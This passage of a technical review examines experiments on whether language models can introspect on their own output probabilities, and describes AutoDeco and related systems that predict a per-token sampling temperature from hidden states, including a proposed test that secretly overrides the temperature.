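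In another test, the researchers trained the GPT-4o that could predict its own behavior on 1,000 ordinary answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then asked it to predict its answers to prompts where this training had changed them. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time, although it had seen no examples of predictions about the new behavior. A model that had only memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behavior.

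Binder and colleagues also tested whether the predictions reflect how likely each answer is. Suppose a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. Its prediction for the second letter should be "a" 70 percent of the time. On one test with lists of animals, training Llama on its own behavior cut the average gap between the predicted and actual distributions from 23.0 to 8.7, where 0 is a perfect match. Training it to predict another model cut the gap only to 21.3. The training examples were sampled at T = 0 and contained no information about how likely the other answers were, so that information must have come from the model itself. The effect was weaker for Llama on other properties.

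Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a model knows its own odds, but the model never stated a probability. It wrote one letter each time, so a user who asks once gets only "a" or "e". The researchers found the match by sampling 20 answers to each prompt at T = 1. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property. If the simulation weights "cat", "bear" and "bat" in the right proportions, the letters could appear in matching proportions without the model representing the number 70 anywhere.

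The ability is also limited. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the third word or the length of a response, or the main character of a story they would write. These failures fit the idea of simulation, because a model can't write a whole story within one forward pass. Llama learned to predict with 74.5 percent accuracy whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would sway it, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the fine-tuned models improved on a task about predicting tokens but not consistently on the other tasks.

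### Judgments of grammar

Fine-tuning might have created the ability that Binder and colleagues measured. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) looked for the ability in 21 open models without such fine-tuning, ranging from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

Researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, like "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". For each pair, they calculated how much more probability the model assigned to the first sentence than to the second. They also asked the model which sentence was better, in eight wordings, and measured how strongly it favored one answer. Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence. But on the 294 pairs without near-unanimous agreement among the models, the two measurements correlated only weakly, at 0.25 or less, even when both came from the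 same model.

Even if the relation is weak, a model's answers could still predict its own probabilities better than they predict another model's. Song, Mahowald and Hu point out that this wouldn't be enough to show introspection, because the gap could come from differences between the two models' probabilities. If two models have similar probabilities, each one's answers about grammar will predict the other's probabilities fairly well. The comparison therefore needs very similar models, such as versions of the open model OLMo-2 trained with different random seeds. A model's answers predicted a very similar model's probabilities about as well as its own. When the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected, and in some comparisons slightly worse.

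The researchers repeated the test with single words, asking which of two better continued a text, which is close to asking about next-token probabilities. They used texts from Wikipedia and recent news, as well as nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where no continuation is correct and models have more room to differ. They again found no advantage for a model's own probabilities.

The questions, however, were about English rather than the model. A model that prefers a rare but correct sentence correctly answers "Which is the better English sentence?", even if it would seldom write that sentence. The results are strong evidence against using a model's opinions about grammar to measure its probabilities, but weaker evidence about how well a model would answer if asked directly which sentence it would be more likely to write.

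### Introspect-Bench

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models about themselves in *Me, Myself, and π*, where π stands for a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each next token. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, contains 796 items in four tasks, and the models received no special training for them.

In one task, the model reads a creative-writing request and predicts, without reasoning first, which word it will write at a given position at T = 0. The positions are 1 to 10 in the main text but 1 to 3 in the appendix. Accuracy ranged from 38 percent for Hermes 4 405B to 60 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Naphade and colleagues don't compare this with guessing the most common word, although many answers probably begin with the same few words. The model also doesn't need to forecast the first word, because the request is in the prompt and it can write the word it would have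 started with. Binder and colleagues avoided this shortcut by asking about letters.

Another task uses 196 ethical dilemmas with two options each. The researchers had the model reason about a dilemma and then write probabilities for the two options, and they averaged the results over ten runs. They also asked for the probabilities without reasoning, both as a direct answer and as a prediction of what the model would conclude after reasoning. They compared the results using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned answers than its direct answers were.

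The probabilities here are numbers the model writes, not the probabilities of its tokens. A model that always writes "0.7" for option A might still choose A every time when asked to pick, as GPT-4.1 did with "heads". The task therefore tests whether one of the model's statements predicts another.

Hedging alone could also explain the improvement. Suppose the reasoned answer is 60 to 40 and the direct answer is 95 to 5, a divergence of 0.56 nats. A model that always predicted 50 to 50 would have a divergence of only 0.02 nats. If the request for a prediction makes GPT-5.2 hedge, its score would improve whether or not it could predict where its reasoning would lead. Naphade and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B spread its attention over more of the text when it was predicting, and they propose this "attention diffusion" as a mechanism. Giving the direct run the attention pattern from the prediction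 run reproduced 24 percent of the difference in the model's preference. But the prompt for predictions is also longer, which by itself gives the model more text to spread its attention over.

In the other two tasks, the model has to infer an input from an output. In one, it identifies which of several similar questions produced an answer, and in the other it recovers a secret word from clues it wrote. These tasks reveal little about output probabilities, but the study's main comparison includes them.

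### What the comparison with other models leaves open

In that comparison, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Several explanations other than introspection could account for this.

Unlike GPT-4o in the experiment by Binder and colleagues, the other models had no training on the target's behavior. Such a model will predict Llama less accurately than Llama does, even if neither has any special access, because no other model's tendencies match Llama's as closely as its own do. Song, Mahowald and Hu addressed this by including nearly identical models, but Introspect-Bench has none. The published prompts also ask what "you" will write. If the other models received the same wording, they were presumably predicting their own output, and the comparison shows only that different models write different things.

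Naphade and colleagues chose open-ended tasks so that a standard answer wouldn't help. To check this, they measured how similar 11 models' answers were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The similarity between the two closest answers to each item averaged 0.77 to 0.94, depending on the task. They interpret this as low agreement, but it isn't obviously low.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 questions with arbitrary words from a list of 50. Afterward, the model was better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" about those questions. Since the researchers allowed only the 50 words as answers, a model that repeated the word it had learned for each question would also answer correctly.

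Agreement between models can also hide the advantage of using a model's own hidden states to predict its behavior. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained classifiers to predict from hidden states whether a model would answer a question correctly. Classifiers that used another model's hidden states did about as well as those that used the model's own. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 75 to 80 percent of questions, so a classifier could predict one model's success from the other's. On factual questions where the two models differed, a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5 percent, but they gave none in mathematics.

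A small average advantage like the one in Introspect-Bench could therefore be an overestimate or an underestimate, depending on how similar the models are. But the 5 percent comes from classifiers that researchers built, and the models might not be able to report the same information themselves.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means that the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce. The second is that the report must come from second-order computation, in which something in the model represents the model's own processing rather than just responding to it.

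Singh and colleagues showed how easily a test can fail the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues had earlier measured Llama's hidden states as it processed sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and sorted the sentences into two groups based on the measurements. Given some labeled examples, Llama could label new sentences, apparently by using its own hidden states. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the sentences' token embeddings, which don't depend on the network's later computation. When the labels were based on the main pattern of variation in the hidden states, the classifier matched or beat Llama. When they were based on an arbitrary direction unrelated to meaning, Llama did little better than always choosing the more common label.

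A study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had the same weakness. Models had to predict how strongly their hidden states favored a remembered fact or a false claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. For the remembered fact, Llama 3 70B chose the correct one of three labels 46 percent of the time. A classifier that received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 percent of the time.

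To illustrate the second condition, Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside it exceeds a threshold. The program would be accurate and would use information that isn't in the input, but it wouldn't represent its activations as such. They accept that accuracy can't distinguish such a program from a real monitor, and they offer no direct test. Philosophers also disagree about what makes one state represent another, so whether a model satisfies this condition could depend on the theory used.

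In Singh and colleagues' view, the work of Binder and colleagues meets the first of these conditions but not the second. A simulated "Fuji" isn't in the prompt, but the model can read off its second letter without representing the simulation. Whether the work meets even the first condition depends on which methods the outsider may use. Song, Lederman and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in their study of temperature guesses, which allows the outsider any method that requires no more computation than asking the model. For a one-word answer, running Llama on the original prompt takes about as much computation as asking it the hypothetical question. Running it gives the right answer nearly every time, while asking the hypothetical question does so 48.5 percent of the time. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that one could simply run the model.

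The grammar judgments fail the first condition because a nearly identical model's probabilities fit them equally well. Introspect-Bench may meet it relative to the outsiders it tested, but an outsider that had studied the target model might do as well, and simulation could explain any remaining advantage. The correct statements about coins and dice also fail, since making them takes only general knowledge about coins and dice.

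Singh and colleagues regard an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the best-controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose apartments, refrigerators and other things for 100 imaginary people with randomly generated preferences. The training data contained the choices but not the preferences. When asked how much each feature mattered, GPT-4o gave weights that correlated at 0.54 with the ones its choices implied. It couldn't have got these weights from the prompt or from common sense. But it may have stored facts about its preferences during training and looked them up later, without observing any decision as it was made.

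### Changing a hidden state while repeating a sentence

In September 2026, Aoki and colleagues defined a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if an observer who knows only the input and output texts can't reliably recover the quantity, but the model can access it because its internal states encode it. They tested whether models could control such a quantity, which is a different task from reporting it.

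The method imitates neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score between 0 and 100, which it couldn't do by writing better because the sentence never changed. A classifier calculated the score from the model's hidden states, for instance from how positive they made the sentence seem, but the model wasn't told this. A more positive state raised the score in one condition and lowered it in another, and in a third the score was random.

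The 120 tests covered four open models, three kinds of text, five depths in the network and two measures of success. Of these, 45 gave a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, but the effects were small and inconsistent. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45, and the larger Qwen3-32B for 6. In the sentiment test at the middle layer, hidden states became more positive over time in every condition, even with random scores.

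The scores themselves might explain some of the successes. As the states drifted toward the positive, scores would rise for a model rewarded for positivity and fall for one rewarded for negativity. A conversation full of high scores is more cheerful than one full of low scores, which could affect how the model processes a neutral sentence without any attempt at control. Significant results were also most common for sentiment, with 24 out of 40. Aoki and colleagues note that failure on this task wouldn't show that the ability is absent, and they tested only open models of up to 70 billion parameters.

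Their definition fits a model's own token probabilities well. Someone who reads a single answer of "heads" can't tell that its probability was 0.999, but the model's logits contain that information. Asking GPT-4.1 how often it would answer "heads" would be a better test than asking about the odds of a coin, because general knowledge about coins suggests 50 percent, while the model answers "heads" nearly 100 percent of the time. Unfamiliar choices would be better still, since the training data may include discussions of how language models flip coins.

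Aoki and colleagues also list the sampling process among their examples of internal states. That description fits the probabilities before temperature is applied, but not the temperature, which the network never receives.

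## AutoDeco, a model that sets its own temperature

A model that makes lopsided choices might do better if it could change its own temperature. The blog post *Getting an LLM to Set Its Own Temperature* (Parhar, 2025) starts with Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. Parhar asked it for a random integer from 1 to 20 at T = 1, without top-k or top-p. Phi-2 writes each of these integers as a single token, so its next-token probabilities show how often the sampler would pick each one. A fair choice would give every integer 5 percent, but Phi-2 strongly favored some.

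Parhar points out that an infinite temperature would remove this bias, because it makes all tokens equally likely. But Phi-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so only about one draw in 2,500 would be an integer from 1 to 20. Parhar's charts leave out all the other tokens. A program that excludes those tokens could just as easily pick the number directly.

High but finite temperatures don't seem to be enough either. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could sample from a uniform or a bell-shaped distribution. The results failed statistical tests at every temperature tried, up to T = 10. However, the other settings stayed at their recommended values. For Qwen3 models, these included a top-k of 20, so raising the temperature could only even out the odds among the 20 most likely tokens.

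Parhar then proposed a technique called ThermoAsk, which lets a model change its temperature partway through an answer by calling a tool. Phi-2 doesn't support tool calls, so Parhar used Qwen2.5-7B. In the example, the model has to solve a sum and then write an abstract poem containing the result. It can request a low temperature for the sum and a higher one for the poem. Parhar shows one such run in the post but doesn't measure whether the answers improve.

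Like a model that reports its token budget, a ThermoAsk model can correctly state the temperature it requested because the number is in its context. It cannot directly check whether the software ignored the request or capped the value.

### From a hidden state to a temperature

AutoDeco doesn't need a written request. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, add two small networks, called heads, to an existing language model. Each has two layers and reads the last hidden state, the same one from which the model computes its logits. For every token, the system goes through these steps:

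1. The language model computes the hidden state and the logits.
2. One head predicts a temperature from the hidden state.
3. The other head predicts a top-p value from the hidden state and the predicted temperature.
4. The software divides the logits by the temperature, applies the top-p cutoff and draws a token.

In the soup example, suppose the heads predict a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.95. The temperature changes the probabilities to 0.91 for "hot", 0.07 for "salty" and 0.02 for "thin". The top-p cutoff then removes "thin", which leaves "hot" with about 0.92 and "salty" with about 0.08. The heads might predict quite different values for the next word.

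Wang and colleagues report that the heads usually add 1 to 2 percent to generation time. On a 7-billion-parameter model, writing 1,000 tokens took 18 to 26 seconds, depending on prompt length, and the heads added a few tenths of a second.

### Training without correct temperatures

The heads learn from recorded text rather than from examples labeled with the correct temperature for each token, which nobody knows. At each position, the training program calculates how probable the recorded next token is after the heads' adjustments, then changes the heads slightly to make it more probable. The language model's parameters stay fixed.

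If the recorded word after "The soup was too" is "hot", its surprise is 0.10 nats at T = 0.5 and 0.65 at T = 2, so the program lowers the predicted temperature. If the word is "thin", its surprise is 3.99 nats at T = 0.5 and 1.62 at T = 2, so the program raises it. Over many similar positions, the prediction settles where the recorded tokens are as likely as the adjusted probabilities imply. Mikhaylovskiy used the same condition to estimate the temperature of a whole text, but the heads learn to apply it one token at a time.

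This kind of training needs every step of the calculation to be differentiable, meaning that a small change in a setting produces a small, calculable change in the result. The program doesn't make a random draw, which wouldn't be differentiable, because the next token is already in the recorded text. The top-p cutoff is still an obstacle, because a slightly different value usually changes nothing but at some point suddenly removes a token.

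Wang and colleagues therefore train with a soft cutoff. The program ranks the tokens by probability and adds up the probabilities as far as each token to get a running total c. It then multiplies each token's probability by

m = exp(−30 × max(0, c − P))

where P is the predicted top-p, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose T = 1 and P = 0.85. "Hot" has a running total of 0.70 and keeps its full weight. "Salty" has 0.90 and keeps 22 percent of its weight, while "thin" has 1.00 and keeps 1 percent. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.06 and 0.001. Ordinary top-p would keep all of "salty", because it includes the token that crosses the threshold, so the soft version is only an approximation.

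The training text consists of solutions to mathematics problems, written by the language models themselves and then filtered. About 6,000 examples and 400 training steps were enough. At many positions, the model's most likely token matches the one in the training text, and the best temperature is close to zero. Training ignores a large share of these positions, for example 60 percent, to keep the heads from predicting temperatures that are too low. It also gives less weight to tokens to which the model gave very low probability, because they would otherwise push the temperature too high. Because of these two adjustments, the predicted temperature partly reflects the researchers' choices and is not a pure measure of the model's uncertainty.

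An earlier system, described in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), learned to set temperature from comparisons between whole answers. A model answered the same prompt at different temperatures, and a reward model, a network trained to judge quality, scored the answers. If the answer at T = 0.6 scored higher than the one at T = 0.2, the system's temperature module became more likely to choose 0.6 for that prompt. The module could choose one temperature for a whole answer or a new one for each token.

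### Results against default and tuned settings

A revised version of the AutoDeco paper (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests six models on four sets of competition mathematics problems and four general benchmarks, which cover science questions, broad knowledge, coding and following instructions. The default setting is T = 1 with no top-p cutoff. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Math, greedy | Math, default | Math, AutoDeco | General, default | General, AutoDeco |
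|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 44.7 | 43.9 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 49.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31.8 | 35.6 | 38.2 | 35.7 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 54.2 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 69.9 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.9 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 58.6 | 59.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.5 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 63.2 | 63.5 |

AutoDeco's average was never below the default's, but its gains range from over 3 points to almost nothing. The default is also an undemanding comparison for some models. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* lists the recommended settings for the Qwen3 family as T = 0.6, top-p = 0.95 and top-k = 20.

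Wang and colleagues also compared AutoDeco with fixed settings tuned for each benchmark. They tried temperatures in steps of 0.1, kept the best, and then searched for the best top-p. They tuned on the test questions themselves, which gave the fixed settings an unfair advantage, but AutoDeco still scored within one point of them. The best temperature for Llama-Nemotron-8B was 0.8 on one mathematics benchmark and 0.3 on a science benchmark, so no single temperature would have suited both.

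This result is useful for a developer who can't tune every task. But it also means changing the temperature at every token gave little or no improvement over one well-chosen temperature per benchmark. The heads may help mainly by finding a good average temperature for each kind of task. To test this, researchers could measure the average temperature AutoDeco predicts on each benchmark, then run the original model at that fixed temperature. If accuracy stayed the same, the variation from token to token wouldn't matter much.

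### Asking for less randomness

Wang and colleagues noticed that AutoDeco sometimes responded to instructions about randomness. They asked a model to design a drink for each of several emotions. When they added that they hoped for "more innovative and diverse" answers, the predicted temperature and top-p rose. When they asked for answers "as certain as possible", both fell.

The two versions of the paper differ on how reliable this was. According to the 2025 version, the effect appeared only occasionally, so the researchers trained for it. They added requests for high or low diversity to some prompts and penalized the model if its predicted values didn't rise or fall to match, compared with no request. They then measured the effect on 100 questions. The 2026 version also reports a test on 100 questions, with different numbers, but it doesn't mention any special training and describes the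 ability as learned unexpectedly.

| Version | Instruction | Average temperature | Questions where it moved as asked | Average top-p | Questions where it moved as asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | None | 0.72 | | 0.79 | |
| 2025 | Low diversity | 0.61 | 99% | 0.73 | 97% |
| 2025 | High diversity | 0.82 | 96% | 0.83 | 85% |
| 2026 | None | 0.59 | | 0.84 | |
| 2026 | Low diversity | 0.48 | 99% | 0.75 | 99% |
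| 2026 | High diversity | 0.66 | 90% | 0.89 | 96% |

The 2025 figures come from a model trained to respond this way, so it is unclear whether an AutoDeco model responds this consistently without the extra training.

The changes are consistent but small. With the 2026 temperatures and no top-p cutoff, "hot" in the soup example would have a probability of 86 percent without an instruction, 92 percent after a request for low diversity and 83 percent after a request for high diversity. In the 2025 version, a request for "no randomness" lowered the temperature only modestly, although following it literally would require a temperature near zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that precise control would require training the language model and the heads together.

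Attention carries information from the instruction into the hidden states of later tokens, which the heads use to predict temperature. A request for innovation may simply make these hidden states more like those of creative writing, where the heads already predict higher temperatures. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the average predicted temperature was 0.61 on competition mathematics and 1.18 on 20 open-ended prompts, such as writing a story about a cat. The instruction can therefore affect the predicted temperature without the model representing temperature as a setting.

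### Other systems that choose a temperature

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, used rewards to train a temperature controller. It reads the last hidden state and either keeps the previous temperature or draws a new one at random from a learned range. When the model solves a math problem correctly, training reinforces both the words and the temperatures that led to the solution. With the controller, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters averaged 40.9 percent accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 39.7 percent for the best alternative. The controller set higher temperatures in uncertain stretches of reasoning and lower ones for calculations and final answers.

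Despite its name, Introspective LLM doesn't report anything about itself in words. Its controller also adds uncertainty by drawing the temperature at random, so even someone with the weights and the full text couldn't always work out which value it had used.

Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, proposed using the prompt to choose one temperature before generation starts. Their system reads hidden states from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and places the prompt on scales such as formal to playful. It averages temperatures that the researchers assigned by hand to the ends of these scales, such as 0.30 for rigorous and 1.50 for playful. The system beat the best fixed temperature on a test of open-ended instructions, 30.0 to 25.7 percent, but did worse than greedy decoding on school mathematics problems.

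### What the heads reveal about the model

AutoDeco shows that a model's hidden state contains information about how much randomness suits the next token. The heads learned only from mathematics, yet they predicted higher temperatures for stories, so they hadn't just memorized one good setting. But although a small network can extract this information, the language model may not use it or be able to put it into words. When researchers changed Llama's internal representation of entropy, for example, its predictions barely changed.

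An ordinary model never receives its temperature, and as Comșa and Shanahan note, developers don't train it to detect the value either. AutoDeco differs in that its predicted temperature depends only on the text and the weights, so the model could in principle work out its own temperature before writing a word. Anyone with a copy of the weights could do the same by running the heads.

However, the published design gives the language model no new way to do this. The heads come after the last layer, and their predictions don't go back into the network, which receives only the chosen token at the next step. The network's parameters are also unchanged, so it computes the same logits as the original model for the same text. If the original model would answer "What is your temperature?" by denying that it has one, the AutoDeco version will give that denial the same logits, even while its heads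 are setting a temperature.

A correct answer also might not show that the model knows its temperature. The models that Song and colleagues tested answered HIGH or LOW according to the style of the sentence. An AutoDeco model usually does use a higher temperature for creative text, so judging by style alone would often give the right answer.

### Overriding the temperature in secret

Wang and colleagues tested whether instructions can change the temperature, but not whether a model can report it. Researchers could test this by having an AutoDeco model write several hundred tokens, using the heads' predicted temperatures in some runs and secretly substituting a different temperature in others. Because the temperature changes with every token, they would then ask the model for its average over the passage. They would sample this answer at the same low temperature in every run.

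Suppose the heads predict an average of 0.6, but the software uses 1.1. The answer would suggest where the model got its information.

| Model's answer | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| About 0.6 | The internal information that the heads use, or a guess based on the type of task |
| About 1.1 | Unusual words in the text it wrote |
| The same number for every task and setting | Documents about language models |

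The researchers would have to use the same style request in every run. They would also have to record the heads' predictions during the override, because unlikely words change the hidden states and so may change the predictions. To tell whether the model is using internal information or guessing from the task, they would compare passages of the same type for which the heads predict different temperatures. Other models would judge the same passages as a baseline.

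In a stricter version, the software would apply the override but force the model to write the same tokens as before. The published AutoDeco model couldn't detect the override, because its network would receive the same input.

The test would be more informative for a model trained together with its heads, which Wang and colleagues plan to build. Such a model might learn to represent the temperature its heads are about to predict. If so, its report should follow the prediction even when the sampler used another value. Engineers could let the model report the real value by feeding the applied temperature back into the network at each step. It would then be reading the temperature from its input, as it does with a token budget, so a false number in the input would produce a false report.
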